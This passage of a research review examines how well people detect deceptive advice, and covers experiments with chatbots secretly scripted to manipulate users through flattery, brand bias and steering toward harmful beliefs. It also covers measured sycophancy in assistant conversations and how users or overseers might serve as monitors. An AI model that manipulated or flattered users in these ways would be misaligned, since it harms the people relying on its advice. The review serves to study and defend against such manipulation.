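The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the more plausible ones. Still, the physicians had the texts in front of them, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Chanda and colleagues think a text about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer when it only discusses the same subject. The judges in the consultancy experiments made a similar mistake with genuine quotations from stories. The physicians' expertise didn't reliably prevent this mistake, although the paper doesn't show whether the most experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

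Experts who know the facts can also still make bad decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside an AI's estimate of the risk. In 19.4% of cases where the AI was wrong but the resident had classified the image correctly, the resident still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Residents made the opposite mistake, classifying the image wrongly but keeping the right plan, in only 4.3% of evaluations. Deciding what to do about a finding involves weighing risks, and a doctor who feels unsure of that judgment may defer to the AI even when she has read the image correctly.

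Long or complicated work is harder to check too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* accepted code because working it out independently would have taken too long, even though each program contained just one function. A programmer reviewing thousands of lines has to choose which parts to read closely, and may skip an important one.

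An advisor can also steer an expert without making any mistake she could find. Suppose two painkillers would both suit a patient, and the maker of one has paid for the software that recommends it. The doctor could check everything the software told her about that drug and find it true. Her medical training would limit the harm by helping her reject a clearly unsuitable drug, but it would not reveal the payment.

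## How do time pressure, stakes and rarity change detection?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, one program in three contained a hidden defect, and the programmers' only job was to get the code right. A client outside the laboratory may have a few minutes to decide, a lot to lose, and an advisor who is honest nearly all the time. Each of these conditions could change the client's sensitivity, their suspicion threshold, or both.

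### Time limits and workload

The best evidence on time limits comes from judgments of news. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, gave 760 Americans 16 true and 16 false headlines and paid them 5 pence for each one they judged correctly. About half had to answer within six seconds, and the rest had no time limit. The limit lowered d′, a measure of how well people tell true headlines from false ones, from 1.44 to 1.17, and hardly changed their threshold for calling a headline true. Given a true and a false headline side by side, people would pick out the false one about 85% of the time without the limit and 80% with it.

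The time limit was mild, since people in a pilot study without one took a median of 6.9 seconds. Both groups were more inclined to call a headline false than true, the opposite of the truth bias people show when judging speakers.

Phishing emails, which pose as legitimate messages to obtain passwords or money, are closer to manipulative advice because the sender wants the reader to do something. In *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, each with 191 people who sorted genuine and phishing emails under high or low time pressure. Sensitivity was higher when people had more time. Their readiness to call an email phishing depended on how many suspicious features it had. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person,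 also found lower sensitivity (d′) when people had two or four seconds than when they had ten.

The effect of workload is less clear. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 115 university students and staff handled emails that included four phishing attempts. Participants with a heavy workload fell for an average of 2.60 of the four, and those with a light workload fell for 2.79, a difference small enough to be chance. The content of the email mattered much more: 30% of participants fell for a request for credit card details, but 88% fell for an email that pretended to come from someone they knew. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) did find that a heavy email load could make people less accurate, in an experiment where half of the emails were phishing.

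Time pressure also seems to make people copy more of an AI system's mistakes. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of one minute per alien. In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's recommendation before answering copied its poor answers significantly more often if they had the timer.

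An earlier experiment had the same 159 people work both with and without timers. It found only a small increase, from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. But people who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers were removed, which would have hidden some of the effect.

Copied mistakes alone can't show whether sensitivity or the threshold changed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure raised the average weight pathologists gave to AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54, but that average combines good and bad advice, so it can't show which changed either.

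*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people under time pressure followed less of the AI's correct advice and rejected less of its wrong advice. If they had only become more or less willing to accept advice, one of these would have improved and the other worsened, so they seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

The second study is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), in which Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave either the right answer or a confident explanation of the obvious one, at random. In an experiment with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Among those who consulted the chatbot:

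- With no limit, people rejected 25.4% of its wrong answers and 19.7% of its right ones, a d′ of 0.19.
- With 30 seconds, they rejected 27.7% of its wrong answers and 32.6% of its right ones, a d′ of −0.14.

The people in a hurry apparently lost what little ability they had to tell good advice from bad. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and some of their rejections may have been cases where they ran out of time.

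In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who had to hurry. People who choose to check for longer also often do better, but that is much weaker evidence that extra time helps. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* felt they had been more thorough on the defects they fixed, but they may have found those defects easier to investigate. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who copied more of the AI's mistakes also answered faster, which could reflect boredom or trust in the AI as easily as lack of time. In a study of clinical notes that Swaroop and colleagues cite, though, people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and were still less accurate on them.

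Busy people are also likely to skip checking altogether, an effect that experiments miss when they demand a verdict. Before the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work less when they were rushed, when little depended on the work, and after the AI had done well several times. One said that when really busy they "might not even realize" they were accepting its output without thinking. Because people who never consider whether advice might be wrong can't use their ability to spot errors, time pressure may do more harm outside the laboratory than the fall in d′ suggests, although 12 people's recollections are thin evidence for that.

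### When the deceiver has more to lose

High stakes can mean that the advisor badly wants to be believed, that the client gains something by judging correctly, or that a bad decision would do serious harm. Critics of lie-detection research have mostly meant the first of these. They argue that laboratory lies are hard to detect because the students telling them have little to lose.

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, trace the argument for easier detection at high stakes to the leakage hypothesis, which goes back to Darwin. Under this hypothesis, a liar facing serious consequences should feel fear or guilt, which is hard to hide and shows in the face or voice. Maureen O'Sullivan and colleagues, who hold this view, call the usual finding of near-chance accuracy a "mistaken conclusion".

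Experiments that varied the liar's motivation gave mixed results. In 1983, Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that observers who could see or hear the liars caught more lies from motivated liars than from less motivated ones, but observers who had only the words caught fewer. Chatbot users normally have only the words. A chatbot also has no obvious equivalent of a trembling voice, so raising the stakes for the company behind it probably wouldn't make its lies easier to detect.

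Bond and DePaulo compared studies with more and less motivated speakers, including suspects in police interrogations. More motivated speakers looked more deceptive whether they were lying or telling the truth, particularly when judges could see them, but their lies were no easier to detect. An honest broker who is desperate to keep a client may therefore look as suspicious as a dishonest one.

Hartwig and Bond also tested the critics' argument by measuring how well statistical formulas could identify lies from several cues at once. They pooled 144 samples, with 9,380 speakers and 26,866 messages. The formulas were right nearly 70% of the time, and their accuracy was stable across settings, including different levels of motivation and emotion. If the formulas favored neither verdict, 70% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, far above the 0.20 for human judges.

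Two large reviews found no clear difference in how well people detected lies between studies with highly motivated liars and other studies. This counts against the critics' claim that lies become easy to detect once something important depends on them. It isn't conclusive, because the two groups of studies also differ in many other ways.

### Paying people to be right

Clients might also do better if they had more reason to try. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* with questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model would nearly always get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing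 for declining.

| How the experiment worked | Right answers, unpaid | Right answers, paid | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice on request, payment explained once | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| AI advice on request, reminder before each question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| AI advice shown automatically, reminder before each question | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

The table covers only people who had AI advice. In the first two of these experiments, people without advice got between 27% and 33% of the questions right. Across all three experiments, they declined between 17% and 41% of the questions.

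Payment helped, but participants still did badly. In the first row, those who stood to win or lose money were right 17% of the time and wrong about 81%. They lost roughly 6 cents per question, though they could have lost nothing by declining every time. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for paid participants without AI.

We can't tell from these experiments whether payment made people more discerning, because the AI's advice was nearly always wrong and they had almost no chance to reject good advice by mistake. In the first of the three experiments, paid participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants, but payment may only have made them warier of AI in general.

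Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments can show whether people detected wrong advice better or just became more suspicious, because its chatbot was sometimes right. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Among those who consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers and 7.8% of its right ones, for a d′ of 1.22. People with no payment or feedback rejected 20.0% and 12.4%, for a d′ of 0.31. Payment and feedback together therefore greatly raised sensitivity without making people more suspicious of correct advice.

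The payment and the feedback came together, so either could be responsible. Jones and colleagues found that feedback alone made people much less likely to follow an assistant that was always wrong. But motivation probably contributed too. Trying harder could help with Shaw and Nave's puzzles because anyone who doubted the chatbot could work out the answer, whereas the paid viewers in the San Diego experiment had only the speaker's words and manner to go on.

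Trying harder doesn't always help people assess the advice in front of them. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants who faced losing money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they used the advice less appropriately overall than people without that pressure.

These payments also differ from the stakes in most real decisions. Shaw and Nave's participants lost the same reward whether they accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. A patient who accepts manipulative advice to have an operation may suffer far more than one who rejects honest advice and asks another surgeon. When one error does more harm than the other, a client should change their threshold, even if they can't improve their sensitivity.

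People say they are more careful when the stakes are high. One user Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they wouldn't use AI output directly for a high-value task. But Clare's students considered a job applicant's honesty about as often whether or not the appointment would affect them.

### When manipulation is rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it best from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. People could be raising their threshold for reporting a target, which makes sense if nearly everything they see is harmless. They could also be paying less attention, which would lower their sensitivity.

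The evidence from phishing is mixed. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which malicious emails made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. The rarer they were, the harder participants found them to spot. However, the experiment had only 33 participants, all students. Sarno and Neider also found an effect. In their study, low prevalence made people less able to tell malicious emails from legitimate ones, so a more cautious threshold for flagging emails can't be the whole explanation.

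In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the low prevalence effect with real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group, and Wei found no significant difference between the groups in sensitivity, threshold or the share of phishing emails missed. In the experiments on the Park-Levine model, people also caught about the same share of lies whether lies were rare or common.

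This conflict may arise because people can adjust to rarity only if they know about it. Judges who never learn which statements were lies may have little idea how many lies they have heard. Rare events are also hard to study. If 1% of emails are phishing, each participant has to sort a thousand emails to see ten phishing ones. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails for this reason and lists the choice among its limitations.

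Experiments on advice rarely use a realistic rate of misleading advice. The judges in consultancy experiments knew that their advisor would be wrong about half the time, and every participant in *AI Watchdog* had a manipulative chatbot. If the low-prevalence effect applies to advice, so that people miss more manipulation when it is rarer, these experiments overstate how often people would catch an advisor who manipulates them once in a hundred conversations. A filter that blocks most manipulative messages would also make people more likely to miss the ones that get through.

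### How suspicious should a client be?

Even if a client never gets careless and always chooses the best threshold, rarity has a very large effect on how much manipulation they catch, as the model of two bell curves shows. Suppose the client has a d′ of 1.5, which is better than most people managed in the experiments on advice. Their unease then averages 0 standard deviations in honest conversations and 1.5 in manipulative ones.

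For any level of unease x, the model gives the odds that a manipulative conversation, as opposed to an honest one, would produce it:

likelihood ratio = e^(d′x − d′²/2)

The client should flag the conversation if this ratio is greater than B, where:

B = (honest conversations / manipulative conversations) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Solving for x gives the best threshold:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(B)/d′

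If half of conversations are manipulative and both errors are equally bad, B is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the threshold is 0.75. If only 1% are manipulative, B is 99 and the threshold rises to 0.75 + 4.60/1.5 = 3.81. At the same 1% rate, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, B falls to 99/50 = 1.98 and the threshold to 1.21.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
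|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 1% | Equal | 3.81 | 1% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 50 times as much | 1.21 | 62% | 11% |

The client is equally good at detecting manipulation in all three rows, but when manipulation becomes rare, the best policy changes from flagging 77% of it to flagging 1%.

When manipulation is rare and rejecting good advice is as bad as accepting bad advice, missing 99% of manipulation can be the best policy. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, a client who never suspects anyone will make 100 errors. With the threshold of 3.81, the client would catch one manipulative conversation and hardly ever accuse an honest advisor, making slightly fewer than 100 errors. A client who kept the threshold of 0.75 would catch 77 manipulative conversations but wrongly accuse honest advisors about 2,250 times.

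Suspicion becomes worthwhile when a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit, a client who never suspected anyone would lose 5,000 units. A client with a threshold of 1.21 would miss about 38 manipulative conversations and turn away a great deal of honest advice, with about 1,130 false alarms, but would lose only about 3,050 units in total.

A less perceptive client gains much less from being suspicious. With a d′ of 0.5, about the value for readers who used Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot, the best threshold in the last row would give a hit rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this client should flag practically nothing.

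Real clients don't calculate thresholds, and they rarely know how common manipulation is. The model also assumes that a client can only accept or reject the advice, when in practice they can often make a simple check first. Still, it shows that a low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean a client is gullible. Someone who mostly deals with honest advisors and could easily recover from an occasional bad recommendation may be right to suspect almost nobody.

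That same person would be nearly useless to a company or regulator that relied on users to report a manipulative chatbot. A user who buys a slightly worse fitness tracker loses a few dollars, but the chatbot may be misleading thousands of others in the same way. If we count their losses too, a miss might well do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the user ought to flag 62% of manipulative conversations instead of 1%. But the user would then have to doubt one honest recommendation in nine, mostly for the benefit of strangers.

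A user who considers only their own interests will therefore keep the higher threshold and flag only the few most blatant conversations. If 100 such users each had one manipulative conversation and judged it independently, there would be about a 35% chance that none of them flagged theirs.

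## Do warnings, labels and training help?

Without help, most users don't notice when a chatbot is manipulating them, so researchers have tried warnings, training and software that monitors the conversation. These measures may make users better at telling manipulative advisors from honest ones, or they may only make users more suspicious of all advisors.

### Making people suspicious

The simplest aid is to warn people that they may hear lies. Kim and Levine tested the effect of suspicion in 2011. As Levine summarises the results in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, suspicion makes people more accurate on lies and less accurate on truths, and the two effects cancel out.

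The model of two bell curves predicts this. Judges in Bond and DePaulo's review correctly identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of truths for lies. If a warning only lowered their threshold for calling a statement a lie by 0.3 standard deviations, they would catch 59% of lies but disbelieve 51% of truths. Their accuracy would stay at 54%, so the warning wouldn't help them work out which advisor to doubt.

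Mariëlle Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 that distrust has a worse effect. They had some participants squint, which is associated with distrust, and others widen their eyes, which is associated with trust. Participants then judged liars and truth-tellers from nonverbal behaviour alone. Those who squinted rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another.

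Levine doubts these results, because people usually do slightly better than chance and almost never this much worse. Stel and colleagues thought that distrustful people relied more on false signs of lying, such as blinking or looking away. But these signs are mostly unrelated to lying, so relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance, not far below it. Levine thinks such a result would require very unusual speakers. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) answer that suspicion differs from distrust, because a suspicious person is unsure about someone's motives, while a distrustful person expects them to be bad. They add that judgments based on hand movements, one of the signs participants used, really do tend to be wrong.

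Levine's argument is stronger. Hand movements are a weak sign, and only 27.8% of participants mentioned them, so they could hardly have produced such a large reversal. But the distinction between suspicion and distrust matters when designing a warning. A warning can give clients a reason to be unsure ("This advisor earns a commission") or state the conclusion for them ("This chatbot is manipulating you").

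### Training and inoculation

Training does a little better than suspicion alone. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Valerie Hauch and colleagues pooled experiments and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. If each person judged 16 statements, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points, so the gain would be about four points, from 54% to 58%.

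Trainees became better at recognising lies and no worse at recognising truths. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have disbelieved more truths, so training seems to slightly improve people's ability to tell the two apart.

Researchers often try to protect people from online manipulation through psychological inoculation, which exposes them to weakened examples of a tactic so that they will recognise it later. In the inoculation game *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who produces misinformation. Afterwards, they rate tweets that use common misinformation techniques as less reliable. But they would also do that if the game had made them doubt all tweets. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on such games using signal detection theory. They concluded that players had become more inclined to call any news false, but no better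 at telling true news from false.

More recent evidence, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, is mixed. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2026) pooled 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrustful in general. But in five studies by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024), with 7,286 people, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic but didn't help them tell true content from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

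These findings are compatible, because recognising a tactic is a different skill from judging whether a message is true, and accurate news can also be emotional. Chatbots would pose the same problem. DarkBench, a test for manipulative tactics such as flattery and brand bias, found them in roughly half of conversations across 14 language models. A user who learned to spot flattery would therefore often spot it in assistants with no hidden aim.

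### A barking watchdog

The *AI Watchdog* experiment, published in August 2026, also compared training before a conversation with warnings during it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups read a briefing on the chatbot's five tactics before starting, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message. Two other groups had the animated watchdog, whose warnings named the suspected tactic and prompted the participant to think again. One of these could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

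| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Chatbot's suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Dismissable warnings | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The extra writing made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to make both kinds of help more effective. Only the dismissible warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. The briefings may also have had an effect that the experiment couldn't confirm because the groups were so small.

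The manipulations were clear enough to detect. Two coders who couldn't see the script agreed with it on about 95% of a sample of 150 messages. Each identified 45 of the 51 scripted manipulations and saw manipulation in only 2 of the 99 neutral messages, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. But the coders were the study's two lead authors, and they worked from written definitions and had no other task. Most participants had no definitions and were busy choosing hotels and restaurants.

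The 80% of participants who flagged nothing may still have noticed something. Some may not have bothered to click, and others may have thought the flattery harmless. When the researchers asked afterwards how present manipulation had been, on a scale from 1 ("very absent") to 7 ("very present"), every group's average fell between 3.1 and 3.6. So people who had flagged almost nothing did not rule out manipulation, although the question itself may have made them wonder about it.

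It is also unclear whether the warnings made people more discerning. In the group with dismissable warnings, the software missed about 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations per person and gave about 4.1 warnings on the 18 neutral messages. Nearly a third of its warnings were on messages that weren't meant to be manipulative. Participants may have responded by rejecting more of the chatbot's suggestions in general. We can't check this because the researchers report how often people followed manipulative suggestions, but not how often they followed ordinary ones.

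The hotel choice is the best evidence that the warnings helped, because the hotel the chatbot favoured was clearly the worse deal. Four people with dismissable warnings (13%) chose it, compared with 15 people without help (half). In most of the other decisions, participants could only accept or decline a suggestion, and declining wasn't clearly better.

### Showing users the hidden aim

The watchdog had to guess at the chatbot's tactics. Smith and colleagues gave users much better information through DISARM, an interface they described in October 2026. Their 488 participants each chose a topic they had weak or uncertain beliefs about, then exchanged at least seven messages with an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent secretly tried to persuade them of something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

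After the agent's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 saw no disclosures.

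On a scale from 0 to 100, participants without disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, while those with disclosures moved 3.3 points. The 12-point difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: about 8 to 16).

Disclosures may have reduced the agent's influence by more than the published 78%. The researchers offered people the topics they had first rated lowest. Some of those ratings would have been low partly by chance, because people place a slider inconsistently, and would have tended to rise the second time whatever the agent said. If this accounted for 3 points in each group, the agent moved people by about 12 points without disclosures and hardly at all with them. However, people who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds.

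Such an interface would be hard to build in practice. DISARM displayed the tactic and hidden aim that the agent chose before each reply, so it didn't have to detect anything. A company that wanted its chatbot to mislead people wouldn't provide this information. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but it agreed with human labellers hardly more often than by chance (a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). The experiment therefore shows how much a near-perfect detector could help if one existed.

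The lack of an honest agent matters more once the detector makes mistakes. Users could safely distrust every advisor tagged by a perfect detector, but a realistic one would sometimes tag good advice. If people dismissed that advice as readily as they dismissed the manipulative agent's, they would lose the benefit of it. Researchers could test this by putting false tags on an honest agent and seeing whether people realise the tags are wrong.

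### Software that detects lies

Software can also help people judge other people. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues trained a language model on 1,536 written statements about weekend plans, half of them false. They then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each, with 50 pence for a correct verdict. These judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that accusing a writer could cost the writer a bonus.

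| Judge | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the software | 15.7% | 22.7% | 46.5% | −0.26 |
| People shown its prediction | 36.9% | 23.9% | 56.5% | 0.37 |
| People who could buy its prediction | 32.5% | 31.0% | 50.8% | 0.04 |
| The software alone | 80.8% | 47.1% | 66.9% | 0.94 |

Without the software, people accused only 19% of authors, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. When everyone saw the software's prediction, accusations rose to 30%. Almost all of the additional accusations were against liars, so the software helped people tell liars from truth-tellers and didn't just make them more suspicious. The human judges' hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ values are calculated from the accusation and accuracy rates in the paper.

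Other judges could choose whether to buy the prediction for 5 pence, and 31% of them did. Buyers accused 85% of the authors whom the software classified as liars, compared with 40% among people who saw the prediction without asking for it. The software also classified nearly half of truthful statements as lies, so those who trusted it most made many false accusations. An aid that is too quick to classify statements as lies can thus make its users too quick to accuse. Across all the judges offered the choice, the accusation rate rose to 32%, but only about half of the accusations were correct.

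Timing also affects how much people use such advice. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants secretly choose whether to split a prize or try to steal all of it. They talk beforehand and almost always promise to split, but 46% steal. Viewers predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time, while software that used information such as contestants' faces, voices, words and ages was right 65.6% of the time. Telling some viewers the contestant's real choice after each of 20 predictions didn't make them more accurate.

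In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips. The researchers told some of the participants that four contestants were very likely to steal or very likely to split, and three of these four flags were correct. The table shows how likely people thought it was that these four contestants would steal.

| When the flag appeared | Flagged as likely to split | Flagged as likely to steal |
|---|---|---|
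| No flag (same clips) | 37.4% | 43.7% |
| Before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% |
| After the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% |

When flags appeared before the clip, accuracy on the contestants flagged as likely to steal rose from 40.7% to 60.9%. When they appeared afterwards, it rose only to 46.9%, which could be chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think that people who see a flag first look for evidence that supports it, while people who have already formed an opinion tend to keep it. A warning about an advisor should therefore probably come before the advice. But if this explanation is right, a false warning will also do more harm to an honest advisor when it comes before the advice than when it comes after.

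People can also rely too much on a poor aid. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth and could then switch to an AI's guess. Those who didn't know that the AI was right only 20% of the time ended up less accurate than they had been on their own. Telling participants the AI's accuracy prevented this loss. An AI that was right 60% of the time helped whether or not participants knew its accuracy. The makers of a manipulation detector should therefore publish its error rates, since users can't easily work them out.

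A general-purpose AI model may be no better at detecting deception than a person. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) had AI systems judge people's honesty. In one set of results, the AI recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, because it judged most people to be lying. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished lies from truths, was only 0.21, about the same as for people.

### Noticing without resisting, and resisting without noticing

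People who notice manipulation don't always resist it, though warnings and training often rest on the assumption that they will. In a 2024 experiment by Tobias Werner and colleagues, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people who recognised that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted. Readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment chose books marked "Sponsored" almost as often as unmarked ones. In *AI Watchdog*, people who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages (a correlation of 0.19), but were no less likely to follow the chatbot's suggestions.

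DISARM's disclosures also changed what people thought of the agent more than what they planned to do. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the agent had good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51, a drop of 0.84 standard deviations, while willingness to act on its advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations. Even with the tags on screen, 40.5% of participants' messages showed no resistance.

People may have good reasons for following advice they know is biased. A traveller can see that a chatbot favours one hotel and like that hotel anyway. Others want to correct for the bias but don't know by how much, which also happens when advisors disclose conflicts of interest. Some can't say what is wrong. For example, one person in an early test of DISARM had sensed that the agent "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

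People can also resist without accusing anyone, as most of those with dismissable warnings in *AI Watchdog* did. DISARM's users challenged what the agent said roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives. Users who more often disputed its claims or told it that its advice didn't suit them tended to move less toward the harmful belief (a correlation of −0.13). Challenging its motives was not clearly related to the direction in which people's beliefs moved. These correlations are weak, and people who were harder to persuade may simply have argued more.

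Still, a client can ask for other options, or for the price of the alternative, without first deciding whether the advisor is honest. An honest advisor loses little by answering, so asking does much less harm than a false accusation. These questions work best when the client can check the answers. However, they leave no record of any suspicion.

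## Can users or overseers serve as monitors?

Clients who ask for the price of the alternative may protect themselves, but they help others only if they report their doubts to someone who can act. A company or regulator could rely on such reports from users, or assign overseers to check an AI system's work. Either way, the company or regulator needs to know how likely a flagged conversation is to be manipulative.

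### How often would a flag be right?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative. The share of flagged conversations that really are manipulative is the positive predictive value, which Bayes' rule gives as:

predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Judges in lie-detection experiments catch 47% of lies and mistake 39% of truths for lies. If users did as well with 10,000 conversations, 100 of them manipulative, they would flag 47 manipulative conversations and 3,861 honest ones. Of the flagged conversations, 1.2% (47 of 3,908) would be manipulative, compared with 1% if users flagged conversations at random.

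Unprompted users flag many fewer conversations. At the rates Sabour and colleagues found for emotional advice (8.1% hits and 2.5% false alarms), they would flag about 8 manipulative conversations and miss 92, while also flagging about 248 honest ones. The share of flags that are correct rises to about 3%.

If 1% of conversations involve manipulation, the odds that a given conversation does are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 1.2 for the judges and 3.2 for the users. That ratio would have to exceed 99 for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. Users who caught half of all manipulation would exceed it only if they flagged fewer than one in 198 honest conversations.

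Small experiments can't measure false-alarm rates precisely enough to show how often a flag would be right. Sabour and colleagues recorded no false alarms about purchases, which taken literally means every flag would be right. But with so few participants, the true false-alarm rate could still be 7%. At that rate, and with the 13.2% hit rate for the plain manipulative agent, only 1.9% of flags would be right.

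### How common is distortion in real conversations?

The 1% base rate is an assumption. The closest real figures come from studies of conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. In about one in 1,300 (0.076%), the assistant showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.

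Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways inconsistent with their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret something often don't return to say so.

Milder cases are more common. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, 7,883 in which users might adopt the assistant's moral judgments in place of their own, and 13,172 in which they handed over personal decisions. If these are all the cases among the 1.5 million conversations, between 0.9% and 1.9% had at least one of the three problems, depending on how much the groups overlap. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships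 and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. Claude was excessively agreeable in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Guidance requests made up about 6% of all conversations, so these excessively agreeable responses occurred in roughly 0.5% of the total.

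An assumed rate of 1% therefore seems reasonable for distortion in a broad sense, but it could be far too high or too low for manipulation. The classifiers screened for possible effects on users, not for a hidden aim. In most of the belief cases, users sought confirmation and the assistant gave it. If a company secretly sold its chatbot's recommendations, the rate of manipulation could easily exceed 1%.

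The table shows how much the predictive value depends on the base rate.

| Share of conversations with the problem | Predictive value at lie-detection rates (47% and 39%) | Predictive value at emotional-advice rates (8.1% and 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076% (severe potential to distort beliefs) | 0.09% | 0.25% |
| 1% (assumed) | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 8% (moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle) | 9.5% | 22% |
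| 25% (flattery in relationship guidance) | 29% | 52% |

A company with limited time to review flags should therefore start with conversations about relationships, even though users seem less suspicious there.

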